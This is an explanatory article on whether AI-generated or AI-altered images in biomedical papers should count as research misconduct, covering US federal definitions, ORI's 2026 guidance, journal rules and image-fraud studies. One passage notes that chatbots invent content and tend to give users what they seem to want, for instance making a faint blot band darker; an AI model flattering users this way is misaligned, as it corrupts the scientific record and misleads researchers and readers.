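# Whether AI-generated and AI-altered images in research papers should count as scientific misconduct

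## Research misconduct, scientific images and generative tools

Papers in biology and medicine rely heavily on images as evidence, such as microscope photographs of cells, scans, and gels that show which proteins a sample contains. Generative AI is software that trains on many existing images, texts or sounds to produce new ones. It can now make a scientific image from a written request, or replace part of a genuine one, well enough that experts often cannot detect it. Journals, universities and research funders therefore have to decide how to treat researchers who use these tools to make or alter images in papers.

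Opinion divides roughly three ways. Some editors and officials hold that using generative AI on research images is misconduct in itself. Others think the existing definitions of misconduct already cover the harmful cases. A third group thinks it depends on the image's purpose and whether the authors disclosed the tool. The disagreement is partly technical and partly about the word "misconduct", which has a narrower meaning in law than in ordinary speech.

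### The US definition and its three tests

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the Public Health Service. The Public Health Service is a group of federal agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health. ORI applies the rules in HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which became binding on institutions on January 1, 2026.

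The rule, as printed in the Federal Register (2024), recognises three kinds of research misconduct: fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. A researcher can commit them at any stage, from a grant proposal to a peer review or a published paper. Fabrication means inventing data or results and then recording or reporting them. Falsification means tampering with a study's materials, equipment or procedures, or altering data or leaving some out, so that the research record is no longer accurate. Plagiarism is taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without proper credit. The research record includes raw data, laboratory notebooks, manuscripts and journal articles, so figures in published papers are part of it. The definition excludes honest error and differences of opinion.

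A picture that fits one of these descriptions does not yet make its author guilty. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, lists three requirements for a finding:

- The conduct departs significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
- The researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- A preponderance of the evidence proves the allegation.

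Accepted practices are those set by federal rules and funding agencies, along with the professional codes and norms that researchers in the field commonly accept. A policy on AI images shared by most journals could therefore help show what accepted practice is, although the regulation does not give a single journal's policy that weight. A person acts intentionally if they aim to do the act, knowingly if they are aware of doing it, and recklessly, roughly, if they are indifferent to a known risk. A preponderance of the evidence means that the fact is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in a criminal trial.

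The institution or HHS carries the burden of proof. A researcher who raises an affirmative defence has to prove it to the same standard, but decision-makers also consider credible evidence of honest error when judging whether the institution has proved its own case. If a researcher claims to have the records behind a questioned result but refuses to hand them over, the refusal is evidence of misconduct. In guidance on honest error, ORI (2025) recommends that institutions review the researcher's records, including raw data, and compare the practices they find with those accepted in the field. For an image, the most decisive record is usually the raw file first saved by the microscope or camera, because comparing it with the published figure shows what changed.

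The regulation covers only work supported by the Public Health Service and applications for that support. But the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across the sciences, defines fabrication and falsification in the same words, so these definitions apply well beyond medicine. Other countries have their own definitions.

### What journals, institutions and funders can do

Journals have very little power over the people who write papers. Editors cannot seize a laboratory's files or compel anyone to testify. They can ask for raw images, reject a manuscript, publish a correction, attach an expression of concern (a notice that warns readers of unresolved doubts) or retract the article. According to *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, a 2025 perspective on image screening at the American Society for Microbiology's journals,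 one problematic figure can be enough to warrant a correction or a retraction. A retraction means that the paper is unreliable, but the reason may be innocent. In *The landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA*, Lou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sorted 2,961 retractions in one branch of genetics by cause and found that error was a factor in 298, about a tenth.

The institution, usually the university or hospital where the researcher works, is responsible for investigating the researcher. Under the federal rule, it must secure the relevant records, if possible before or when it tells the researcher about the allegation. It then holds a preliminary inquiry. If the inquiry finds grounds for a full investigation, the institution has 180 days to complete it unless ORI grants more time. The investigators must interview the researcher. If they recommend a finding, they must state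 in their report who was responsible, whether the conduct was fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and whether it was intentional, knowing or reckless. A designated official of the institution makes the final decision in writing.

ORI reviews the institution's record and can close the case, settle it or make its own finding. HHS can then reprimand the researcher, impose supervision, suspend or end a grant, exclude the researcher from advisory roles or try to recover the money. ORI can also refer a case for debarment, which disqualifies a person from doing business with the federal government, but a different HHS official decides whether to impose it. The researcher has 30 days to contest ORI's findings before an administrative law judge. Institutions may also have standards of conduct that differ from the federal one, so a university can discipline someone for behaviour that ORI would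 not call research misconduct.

An image can therefore break a journal's rule without being misconduct, and this happens often. In 2002 Mike Rossner, then managing editor of the *Journal of Cell Biology*, began screening every submitted image. The Hospitalist, a medical news magazine, reported that from then until 2014 at least 25% of papers had an image that broke the journal's ban on removing spots and blemishes in Photoshop. The journal withdrew its acceptance of only 1%, where the manipulation affected how a reader would interpret the data. An editor can withdraw an acceptance without establishing anyone's state of mind, so even that 1% may include cases that were not misconduct.

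A case still open in November 2026 shows how the responsible bodies divide their roles. Readers of a cancer paper in the *Journal of Translational Medicine* noticed that the rulers photographed beside its specimens had twelve divisions to the centimetre instead of the usual ten, and suspected that AI had generated the pictures. For a *Beijing News* report, *医学实验图片疑似AI生成*, 熊 and 冯 (2026) asked each responsible body what it was doing. The Second Xiangya Hospital in Changsha, the paper's first-listed affiliation, had begun to investigate. The provincial science department had ordered that investigation and was making its own check for misconduct. The publisher, Springer Nature, had not yet replied. There was no finding at that stage, and the odd rulers alone were not enough to support one.

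### Three kinds of figure

How much an altered picture matters depends on its role in the paper. A *primary research image* is itself an observation. In a micrograph of stained tumour tissue, for example, the specimen produced the pattern of light and dark, and a reader can examine it for things the authors never mentioned. A *data visualisation* is a plot, chart or heatmap computed from a dataset, such as a five-year patient survival curve. It also supports a result, but anyone with the data can redraw it and compare. An *explanatory image* illustrates an idea or process. A drawing of a virus attaching to a cell can be wrong and can mislead students, but no result in the paper depends on it.

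Readers can check a plot against the numbers behind it, but a primary image is itself the data. If someone has changed what the image shows, readers can only go back to the raw image or repeat the experiment.

Many disputes over primary images concern the western blot. To make one, researchers separate the proteins in a sample by size in a gel, transfer them to a membrane and use antibodies to make the protein of interest visible as a dark band. A darker band roughly means more of that protein, so readers compare bands from treated and untreated samples.

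### How copied images came to light

Until recently, the usual way to fake a research image was to reuse a real one. In the classic study of the problem, *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) screened by eye 20,621 papers that contained the term "Western blot" and were published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. They found that 782 of the papers (3.8%) had at least one figure containing an image that was used to represent two different experiments.

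Bik and her co-authors sorted the 782 papers by how much work the duplication would have taken. In 230, the same panel appeared twice. Often it was a loading control, the row of bands showing that each lane received the same amount of protein. This is an easy mistake to make when assembling a figure from a folder of similar files. In another 356 papers, one image was a shifted, rotated or mirrored version of the other. In the remaining 196, somebody had altered the image itself, for instance by copying bands or groups of cells within it. The team judged misconduct somewhat more likely in these last two groups, because shifting or altering an image takes conscious effort, but they could not establish intent in any of them. They did not count cosmetic cleaning of a blot's background as a problem, though some journals forbid it.

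The rate ranged from 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which used Rossner's screening, to 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*. This is some evidence that screening works, although authors with something to hide may also have submitted elsewhere.

Newer estimates are much higher, but they come from narrow fields. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025), in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, began by studying which treatments help animals after a type of brain haemorrhage. Hundreds of compounds had apparently succeeded, which seemed implausible because no treatment works in patients, and the team kept finding duplicated images, so they decided to check the images instead. They found problems in 243 of 608 articles (40%), nearly all because of images. Lou and colleagues ran duplicate-finding software on 325 papers that nobody had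 yet retracted or publicly questioned, and it flagged 124 of them (38.1%) for suspected duplication. All 325 came from a suspicious cluster of papers with formulaic titles, mostly about a single bone cancer.

Neither figure is a rate for science as a whole, and the difference between them does not show a tenfold rise since 2016. Aquarius and colleagues used software that compares each figure with a database of about 75 million published images, and 133 of their articles shared an image with a different article. Bik and colleagues looked for duplicates within a single paper, so their method would have missed images shared between articles. The newer study also records how slowly publishers responded. By the end of July 2025, they had corrected 55 of the 243 articles and retracted 19.

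Raw images could also clear people. The haemorrhage study began with 250 suspicious articles and dropped seven. The Scientist's *40 percent of stroke animal studies may have problematic images* reports that some authors sent in their raw files, from which the researchers concluded that the publisher had probably altered unimportant parts of the picture for style. Bik nevertheless told the magazine that the 40% must be an underestimate, since there are "many ways to cheat that would not leave traces"; generative tools have added several.

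### How generative tools make and alter images

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random speckle ("noise") to a very large number of captioned pictures and adjust the model until it can predict the noise well enough to remove it. In the process, the model learns what pictures with a given caption tend to look like. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps, each guided by the user's written request (the prompt). A prompt for a western blot with five lanes and a faint third band produces an image that is plausible given the training pictures but does not record any real gel or protein.

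The same method can replace part of an existing picture, a process called inpainting. The user marks a region, and the program fills it with noise and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. It then removes the noise using the surrounding pixels as a guide, so that texture and lighting match at the border. If the user marks a cell to be removed, the model fills the space with background that resembles the rest of the dish. It cannot recover what lay behind the cell, because the image never contained that information. Inpainting is a *generative edit*, in which the model predicts new pixels from its training data, whereas a *conventional adjustment*, such as a uniform increase in brightness, calculates them from the existing pixels by a fixed rule that anyone can repeat.

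Gu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *AI-enabled image fraud in scientific publications*, gave an early account of what generative tools mean for fraud detection. They forged scientific images in three ways using generative adversarial networks, an older technique in which one program learns to make images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The first method learned from a large collection of pictures and produced new ones of experiments that nobody had done. The second needed only a single image, from which it made variants with the same general look but different fine detail. A dishonest author could present one of these variants as a control group that never existed. The third method removed cells from a real picture or added new ones.

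None of the three leaves the clues that exposed earlier fakes. Copying a band leaves two identical bands, which a patient reader or a matching program can find. A generative model starts from random noise, and different noise gives a different image, so two fakes made to the same specification do not repeat each other. Pasting with editing software also tends to leave a seam where the background or grain changes abruptly. A generative model produces the whole picture in one continuous process, and Gu and colleagues argued that existing forensic tools would find no such irregularity in it. Gu and colleagues also showed medical experts 800 images and collected at least ten ratings of each, on a scale from "definitely fake" to "definitely real". The experts were fairly decided about everyday photographs, but they were less certain about micrographs and tissue images and leaned towards "real".

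Their experiments predate the widespread use of diffusion models, but the argument about noise still applies. Bik made the same point about current tools in *How to Identify and Report AI-Generated Scientific Images* in June 2026. A generated image may show none of the traditional signs of tampering, which are repeated blocks of pixels, inconsistent compression, clone-tool marks and brightness that does not fit the way the image was taken. Bik still advises readers to look for unusually smooth textures and implausible consistency. The twelve-division rulers in the Changsha case, if AI did make them, would be an error of content that no search for duplicates could have caught. An author who used one generated panel in two papers would also leave an ordinary duplicate. Peer reviewers are poorly placed to notice such things because they assume good faith and do not normally see raw files or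 instrument logs.

In 2022, Gu and colleagues knew of no reported case of image fraud using AI. Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha, in *Characterizing Problematic Images in Retracted Scientific Articles*, examined 2,078 image-related retractions from a database as it stood in October 2024. Duplication accounted for 1,827 of them, and gel blots, the category that includes western blots, appeared in just over half. Computer- or AI-generated manipulation was given as the problem in only one retraction notice or discussion. Generated images may have been rare in papers up to that date, or they may have been common but missed because the methods in use were finding only copies.

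## The case for making AI-generated or AI-altered research images misconduct by rule

The best-known rule of this kind dates from January 2023, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* family of journals, announced it in an editorial called "ChatGPT is fun, but not an author". The rule barred authors from submitting AI-generated text and said that "figures, images, or graphics" could not "be the products of such tools". Thorp wrote that a breach "will constitute scientific misconduct no different from altered images or plagiarism of existing works". The only exception was for datasets that researchers deliberately generate with AI as part of a study. *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023), a guest post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, quoted the passage and called the approach "much more black and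 white" than policies that asked authors to describe how they had used the tool.

Most of Thorp's reasons concerned text. *Science* requires authors to sign a licence certifying that their work is original, and Thorp argued that text from ChatGPT is not, because it is "plagiarized from ChatGPT." He also held that a paper should come from human minds, with machines only as tools. He wrote that most of the misconduct his journals deal with arises from too little human attention, as when someone takes a shortcut in Photoshop and no co-author looks closely. These reasons explain why the ban covered every graphic, even a cartoon of a cell, but they are a weak basis for a finding of research misconduct. The federal definition limits plagiarism to taking another *person's* work, which excludes taking ChatGPT's, and carelessness does not count as misconduct unless it amounts to recklessness.

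The comparison with altered images points to a better argument, but it is ambiguous. In *AI-generated images for use in scientific communication*, Šabanović and Tiwari took it to mean "manipulation of data images", which can certainly be misconduct. But altered images range from slips to fraud. When *Science* adopted Proofig, an AI-powered image checker, at all six of its journals in January 2024, it acknowledged that some alterations are inadvertent and may not change a paper's conclusions, and that people rarely alter images to mislead (announcement reproduced in part in Library Learning Space, 2024).

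*Science* has since relaxed its rule on text but not its rule on figures. In a January 2026 editorial, "Resisting AI slop", Thorp explained that authors may use language models to polish their prose without saying so, and to draft text if they declare it. He added that "the use of AI to create figures is not allowed" (quoted in Simanaitis, *Resisting A.I. Slop*, 2026), but did not repeat that a breach is misconduct. His main concern had also moved from originality to the reliability of the literature. In *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, a newsletter post that accompanied the editorial, he listed "bad AI images and text" among the things degrading the scientific record, and promised to keep publishing "papers that we are willing to stake our human selves behind".

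### The argument in four premises

Thorp never set out a full argument for applying the word "misconduct" to AI images. One can be put together from his editorials and from other writers who favour strict rules:

1. Readers trust a research image as a record of an observation.
2. The specimen does not determine what a generative model produces.
3. Readers cannot tell the model's output from a real record.
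4. A plain prohibition deters misuse and is easier to apply than a separate judgement of each case.

On this view, a researcher who includes a generated image in the results gives readers a false record that they cannot detect, so journals should ban the practice outright and treat it as seriously as any other false record.

The premise that readers trust images as evidence is hard to dispute for primary research images. Someone looking at a published micrograph assumes that it shows a real specimen recorded through a microscope. The premise is weaker for plots, which readers can check against the data, and it fails for most explanatory images, since readers don't mistake a drawing of a virus for a photograph. An expert quoted in Dementia Researcher's *Three tips to avoid AI image mistakes in science* called the ethical issues "very different" for images used as evidence and images used to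 explain, and the publisher Elsevier makes the same distinction in its *Updated generative AI policies for journals*. But if an illustration is so realistic that readers could mistake it for a photograph, they will trust it as evidence unless it is labelled as an illustration in the caption.

Even when a microscope blurs or distorts an image, what it records depends on what is on the slide, whereas a generative model's output need not depend on any specimen. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, researchers gave ChatGPT's image tool western blots and photographs of tumours from published studies and asked for changes such as reversing the protein trend while keeping the background. After five to ten attempts on average, they had images that looked like the originals but appeared to show the opposite result.

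The premise is only partly true of edits, however. If a researcher uses inpainting on one corner of a micrograph, the specimen still determines the rest, and an edit confined to an empty corner may leave all the evidence intact. The premise is true of explanatory images but proves nothing, because a specimen doesn't determine what a human illustrator draws either. The risk with explanatory images is error. Šabanović and Tiwari describe the best-known example, a 2024 review article in a Frontiers journal with a grotesque AI-generated picture of a rat's testes and diagrams whose labels were partly gibberish. The journal soon retracted the paper. The figures were worthless, but they did not misreport an experiment, because the article reviewed other people's work.

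The premise that readers can't tell AI-generated images from real ones looks sound for primary images, at least when readers have only the published figure. The experts whom Gu and colleagues tested in 2022 were already unsure about micrographs, and the tools have become far easier to use. Dementia Researcher reports that Mikael Elias, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, made a series of convincing western blots with a one-sentence request to ChatGPT. The premise was false for the rat diagram, which any biologist could see was absurd. Readers might miss a subtler mistake in a diagram, but that would be an error of fact, which they can check against other sources.

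**Deterrence and ease.** This premise has the least evidence. Several writers say a misconduct label would deter people, but none offers data. The closest evidence is the low rate of duplicated images that Bik and colleagues found at the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which differed from other journals in routinely screening images. If screening did lower the rate, the chance of being caught probably deterred authors, regardless of what the journal called the offence.

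A plain rule looks easier to apply. An editor has to ask only whether the author used a generative tool, not what changed, whether it mattered or what the author intended. That has some appeal when the same tools, according to Live Science's *AI images are more convincing than ever*, "blur the lines between illustration, enhancement and fabrication". It would also save labour. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an editorial in *Science*, says that checking AI-generated papers properly takes so much human effort that it is making publishing slower and more expensive.

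But someone still has to show that the author used the tool, and if readers cannot tell, editors usually cannot either. In The Week's *How AI-generated images are threatening science*, Bik says she sees many blots that do not look real, "but there's no smoking gun", and that looking weird "isn't enough evidence to write to an editor". ORI advises that institutions need more than an AI detector's output to prove misconduct. The obvious next step is to ask for the raw image. If the author cannot produce one, or if it differs from the published figure, the institution has the beginnings of an ordinary fabrication or falsification case, and a rule about the tool adds little.

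The rule makes the most difference when an author admits using AI but says that it did no harm, because the editor does not have to argue about whether the edit mattered. It also gives authors a reason to hide their use of AI, since anyone who discloses a small generative edit is admitting to misconduct. The rule does not make it easier to catch dishonest authors who disclose nothing.

Convenience is also the only reason to extend the rule to explanatory images, since a ban on all AI graphics is the simplest ban. This is not a strong reason, because a rule limited to primary images would be almost as simple. Authors generally know whether a figure is a diagram or a result.

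### Scripts instead of chatbots

Some researchers would forbid even cosmetic changes. *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* (Auslander, 2026), a guide for computational biologists, begins with a rule against using generative AI to "create, modify, or cosmetically enhance primary data, figures, or analytical outputs". (LLMs are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT.) The rule covers plots as well as pictures, and it is meant more to keep work checkable than to prevent deceit.

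Computational biologists normally make a figure with a script written in a programming language such as Python or R. Running the same script on the same data gives the same plot, and anyone can read the script to find the line that removed the outliers or changed the scale. A conversation with a chatbot offers neither safeguard. The model may invent things, and it tends to give users what they seem to want. Auslander's examples of requests that should be prohibited include "how can I smooth these plots to make the trend more convincing". Even innocent-sounding requests, such as rescaling the axes or recolouring the chart, may exaggerate a pattern. Researchers may still ask a model to refine or debug the plotting code, as long as the code, not the model, draws the figure.

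The errors a generative model can introduce into an image are a problem even when they are random. If the model is biased towards what the user hopes to see, its errors will also tend to favour the researcher's hypothesis, even if nobody intends this. For example, a scientist who asks for a "clearer" image of a faint band on a western blot may get a darker band, which makes the result look stronger.

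The rule may be stricter than it needs to be for plots. Elsewhere in the same article, Auslander accepts AI-written code when researchers can verify for themselves that it carries out a decision they have already made. A recoloured chart could often meet that condition, since the author can compare it with the data. The best defence of the stricter rule is that the author's private check doesn't help readers, who can rerun a script but cannot rerun a conversation with an AI. For a primary image, the raw file and a list of conventional adjustments let readers retrace the changes, as a script does for a plot.

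Auslander calls for a prohibition but does not say that a breach is misconduct. The article does describe using AI to generate microscopy images as "widely recognized as unacceptable" in experimental fields. If that is right, it is relevant to the federal requirement that misconduct depart significantly from accepted practice, but one scientist's remark is not enough to show what a whole community accepts.

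### Undeclared AI use as falsification

Thorp announced a new rule, but Tang, a biochemist at the National University of Singapore, tries to fit AI use into the existing federal definition of misconduct. Tang's commentary, *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct*, is mainly about text and appeared in *Science Editor*, a publication of the Council of Science Editors. Falsification can involve manipulating the research process as well as the data. Tang argues that an author who has a chatbot write a manuscript and hides the fact misrepresents where the content came from. If the author also fails to check it, the content may be wrong. Tang concludes that this is falsification even if the author did not intend any error.

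Tang wants authors to declare all use of AI, at two levels of detail. If AI helped to produce the results, for instance by analysing data or generating images, the paper should describe its role as fully as any other method. If AI only helped with presentation, which includes polishing the language and drawing schematic diagrams, authors should still give enough detail for others to check, such as the prompts and the original human draft. Tang thinks an author who admits to language polishing but hides an AI-drawn diagram has misrepresented the research. Many journals now allow a late declaration, but Tang wants them to inform the author's institution and threaten retraction, mainly to deter people, especially those who use AI to mass-produce papers. Tang concedes that the idea "may sound extreme or even far-fetched".

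The argument is strained when applied to text. The federal definition concerns whether the record accurately represents the research, which ordinarily means what the scientists did and found. If a chatbot rewrites an accurate description of an experiment and the description stays accurate, the record still represents the research, even if the author broke a journal's rule by hiding the chatbot's use. Tang has to count the writing as part of the research, and also doesn't address the requirement that the author acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

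The reasoning works much better for primary images, because the picture is the data. An author who uses a generative tool to alter the bands of a blot and presents the result as the original has changed the data, and the record no longer shows what the experiment produced. This argument doesn't depend on a special theory of authorship. Images are also harder to check than text. A careful author can compare AI-written sentences with the sources and the results, but can compare a generated band only with the raw image, and a picture generated from nothing has no raw image.

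The argument succeeds here because the old definition already applies, which is a problem for supporters of a new rule. It also supports something narrower than Thorp's ban. Tang objects to *undeclared* use, so by this reasoning an author who openly labels a generative edit has not falsified anything, but *Science* would still forbid the figure. The argument is as weak for explanatory images as it is for text, because hiding the use of AI in a diagram misleads readers about who drew it but not about what the study found.

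### Other calls for a misconduct label

Some publishers' policies already classify certain uses of AI as misconduct. Iowa State University Digital Press' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use and Accessibility Compliance* (2026) forbids authors to generate text, "scientific content, or interpretation" with AI, and says that "Any violation of this policy constitutes scientific misconduct." Read literally, this would cover an AI-generated paragraph of introduction as well as an AI-generated micrograph. An entomology journal's *Editorial statement on the use of generative AI* (2025) lists undeclared use of generative AI as "professional misconduct" alongside fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. The penalty it names is immediate rejection of the manuscript, which editors could impose without calling the undeclared use misconduct.

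The bioethicist David Resnik, of the NIH, and Mohammad Hosseini, of Northwestern University, distinguish two senses of "misconduct" in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026). In the ethical sense, misconduct is behaviour that scientists widely regard as highly unethical, and it lies at one end of a continuum. In the legal sense, it is whatever a regulation or policy defines as misconduct, so an act either qualifies or does not. Thorp's 2023 statement makes good sense as an ethical judgement, but it cannot settle the legal question because *Science* does not write the federal definition.

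Resnik and Hosseini think the existing definition of misconduct clearly covers AI-made fake images. Their proposal concerns the references to nonexistent papers that chatbots sometimes invent. They once thought these were never misconduct, but now argue that an invented reference can be fabricated data when a study's findings depend on it, as in a review that counts how many papers report a side effect. They consider an author who never checked the chatbot's output reckless, because the risk is well known. They hope that saying so will make researchers take the problem more seriously.

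Supporters of an image rule have the same hope, but the label here depends on what the reference does in the paper, not on the tool that produced it. Applied to images, the same test would separate a micrograph from a diagram. It also helps answer the objection that universities could not cope with all the new allegations. Resnik and Hosseini reply partly that only references serving as data would count. Someone who wants to treat every AI-made graphic as misconduct cannot give that answer.

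Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing* (2026) reports that the two also recommend changing definitions of misconduct to state that a person can commit it when using generative AI tools. Their commentary was about plagiarism of ideas. Hosseini explained that the aim is to make users responsible for what the tools produce. The change would therefore stop a researcher from blaming the software, but it would not make using the software an offence.

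### A rule about the tool, whatever the harm

The main objection to Thorp's rule is that it makes using AI misconduct even when nobody is misled. Suppose two researchers each have a micrograph with a speck of dust in an empty corner. One covers the speck with Photoshop's old clone tool, which copies pixels from nearby, and the other uses generative fill. Readers lose nothing in either case, but only the second researcher has broken a rule against AI images. A third researcher who uses the clone tool to delete an inconvenient cell has done something far worse without using AI. The penalties also matter, since a scientist found guilty of misconduct can lose a job, a grant or even a degree.

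The best reply comes from Kayte Spector-Bagdady of the University of Michigan, whose paper *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* (2025) compares three ways the law holds doctors and scientists to account. A patient who sues for malpractice must show an actual injury. In research on human subjects, a scientist who skips a required step, such as obtaining consent, can face punishment even if no participant is harmed, because the risk is high enough to justify rules set in advance. In research misconduct cases, someone must prove afterwards that fabrication, falsification or plagiarism took place and that the researcher was culpable.

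Spector-Bagdady argues that generative AI calls for the approach used with human subjects. She expects researchers to produce false data by accident more often, because the tools invent and copy things, and deliberate fraud to be harder to prove, because the tools make convincing fakes. For example, if accepted practice is to disclose that AI helped to make a figure and the author does not, she thinks the omission should "warrant a response in and of itself", even if nobody can show that the figure is false. She also points out that innocent errors can harm people. In the Baltimore case, a famous dispute over a 1986 immunology paper, the researchers were eventually cleared of misconduct, but by then a junior colleague had spent a year trying to replicate the work.

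This answers the dust-speck example well. Readers of the published figure cannot know that the generative fill replaced only dust, and asking them to take the author's word for it defeats the purpose of publishing the image. A rule set in advance protects them without anyone having to prove harm. But this argument supports a weaker rule than Thorp's. Spector-Bagdady's example is a failure to disclose, not the use of AI, and she asks for "a response", which could be a rejection, a correction or extra supervision. Human-subjects rules show that it can be fair to penalise a breach that hurt nobody, but not that the breach should be called misconduct, as faking data is.

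Making AI-generated or AI-altered images misconduct by rule in federal law would require a new definition. Under the current one, a significant departure from accepted practice is one of the conditions for a finding of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, not a separate offence. The Public Health Service's 1989 definition, which Spector-Bagdady quotes, came close to making it one by including "other practices that seriously deviate from those that are commonly accepted" by scientists. If most journals had banned AI images, that clause might have covered violations, but the current definition has no equivalent. Universities have more freedom, and Resnik and Hosseini note that some already include other kinds of misbehaviour in their own definitions.

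A narrower rule would avoid most of the objection. MST Review, a small journal, discourages AI-generated graphics and requires authors to label them, but it reserves the word "misconduct" for using AI to clean up a micrograph, blot or other research image in a way that hides or changes what the original data showed. Under this rule, removing the dust speck or including a labelled diagram would probably not be misconduct. However, the rule adds very little to what the federal definition of falsification already covers.

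## The case that existing definitions of misconduct already cover AI images

Many research officials see no need for a special offence, because the federal definition, which long predates image generators, describes what a researcher does to the data, whatever the tool. Someone who invents a western blot and publishes it as a result has made up data, whether they used a chatbot, an image editor or a photograph of another experiment. Someone who removes an inconvenient band from a real blot has changed data so that the record no longer represents the research accurately.

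The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy settled on the definition in 2000, after more than a decade of debate. Resnik and Hosseini note that most federal agencies that fund research follow it, and that almost all university definitions include at least fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Universities can therefore handle AI cases under the procedures they already have. Ohio State University applies its ordinary misconduct policy to any allegation that someone used generative AI to fabricate or falsify data, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines*.

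The existing definitions also exclude harmless uses. An author who asks a chatbot to draw a cell membrane for an introduction has not made up any data, so the definitions need no exception for the drawing, whereas Thorp's rule at *Science* would.

### Which images count as data

Resnik and Hosseini expect little controversy about fake images in a manuscript or grant application, because most scientists, ethicists and attorneys would agree that the definition applies. The argument in such a case would be about the researcher's state of mind.

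The harder cases depend on what counts as "data", a term the federal misconduct regulations do not define. Resnik and Hosseini borrow a definition that the White House Office of Management and Budget published in 1999 for research grants. It covers recorded facts that scientists commonly accept as "necessary to validate research findings". A 2019 European Union directive has a similar definition, which includes material that researchers use as evidence.

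Resnik and Hosseini used this test for references, but it also works well for figures. A micrograph that shows tumour cells dying after treatment is necessary to validate the finding that the treatment kills them. A plot of survival times is a result, and the definition of fabrication covers made-up results as well as made-up data. A drawing of how the drug enters the cell does not validate any finding, so an AI-generated drawing cannot be fabrication, no matter how badly the model labels it.

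"Representative" micrographs are harder to classify, but an author who generates one with AI has still made up an observation. Papers often print one such image beside a graph of measurements from hundreds of cells. An author could argue that the measurements are genuine and the picture merely illustrates them, but this defence is weak because readers take the image to be one of the observations that the author measured, and many use it to judge whether the measurements are believable.

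Resnik and Hosseini used the same test to argue that an invented reference can be fabrication when the references are themselves the data. A reference that misdescribes a real paper or gives the wrong year is only poor scholarship. They admitted that their idea was novel and "perhaps even radical", and that the people who wrote the definition were probably not thinking of chatbots. They answered the charge that they were stretching the definition by saying that they were applying its existing rationale to a new situation.

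Their article appeared in March 2026. By August the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) had drawn the same line in its own guidance, according to *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, a commentary from the consulting firm Ankura. This is good evidence that officials can extend the old definition to problems its drafters did not foresee. But the process can be slow. Chatbots had been inventing references for more than three years when the article appeared, and Resnik and Hosseini knew of no expert who had publicly called it misconduct. Fake images needed no such argument, because a picture presented as an observation is plainly data.

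### ORI's guidance on generative AI

On August 14, 2026, ORI published its advice on how the misconduct rules apply to AI, under the title *Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence*. It is part of a series, listed in ORI's *Guidance Documents*, that explains the 2024 misconduct regulation to the institutions that must apply it. ORI marks at least one companion document, *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026), as nonbinding recommendations, and no guidance document can change the regulation.

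The University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, which summarises the guidance for the university's researchers, says that ORI created no new rules for AI. ORI explained how the existing definitions apply. The University of Memphis' *Research with Integrity* likewise tells researchers that the guidance does not treat the use of generative AI as misconduct in itself.

The Office of Research Integrity wants committees to ask whether the research falls within accepted practice "regardless of how generative AI is used". A committee examining a scan that an author cleaned with AI software would ask how people in that field normally clean scans and what they tell readers about it. If most laboratories openly use such software to reduce noise, doing so is not a departure from accepted practice. But the software's popularity would not excuse an author who used it to redraw the edge of a tumour.

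ORI does not require universities to write policies on generative AI, but says such policies may help committees reach a decision. It also says the policies of federal funding agencies may inform what counts as accepted practice in some fields. A university's or funder's rule is thus evidence of what researchers accept. But Ankura warns institutions not to presume that everyone who breaks such a rule has committed misconduct.

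According to the University of Arizona, generating or processing research data with AI may be evidence of fabrication or falsification if researchers don't disclose the use or describe it inaccurately. For example, if a paper's methods section describes a microscope and a camera, and its results section contains a micrograph, readers will conclude that the micrograph was made with that equipment. An author who used a generative model instead has misled them, even if every sentence in the paper is true.

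An inaccurate description is usually stronger evidence of misconduct than silence. An author may forget to name a program, or leave it out because nobody in the laboratory thought it important. But if the paper describes a change as "contrast adjustment" when a model replaced the background, somebody wrote a false account of what happened to the image. It also reassures readers who might otherwise have asked for the raw image.

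ORI's position is narrower than Tang's. ORI's warning concerns AI used on data, while Tang's position also covers undeclared help with the writing. ORI treats non-disclosure as evidence for a committee to weigh, whereas Tang treats it as the offence itself.

ORI recommends that researchers disclose which generative AI tools they used in their research, manuscripts and grant proposals, and how they used them. Disclosure can support a defence against an allegation. It is some evidence of good faith, because people who intend to deceive readers do not usually tell them how. A clear disclosure may also make the record accurate, because readers who know that a model filled in the corner of a micrograph will not treat that corner as an observation.

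Disclosing the use of AI does not guarantee protection from a finding of misconduct. The University of Arizona calls disclosure "not a safe harbor", and a disclosed use that departs from accepted practice may still be evidence of misconduct. Falsification requires an inaccurate record, which a full disclosure would seem to correct, but disclosures are often vague. For example, an author might write in the acknowledgements that "AI tools were used to improve figure quality" when a model had deleted a band from a blot. The statement is true, but no reader would learn from it that the band had existed.

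A researcher who discloses the use of AI could still misreport results. Suppose the researcher sharpens a blot with a generative model, says so in the caption, then measures the darkness of the sharpened bands and reports the numbers as protein levels. The caption is accurate, but the numbers partly reflect detail the model generated. Disclosing AI use also doesn't give a person whose work the model copied the credit they are owed.

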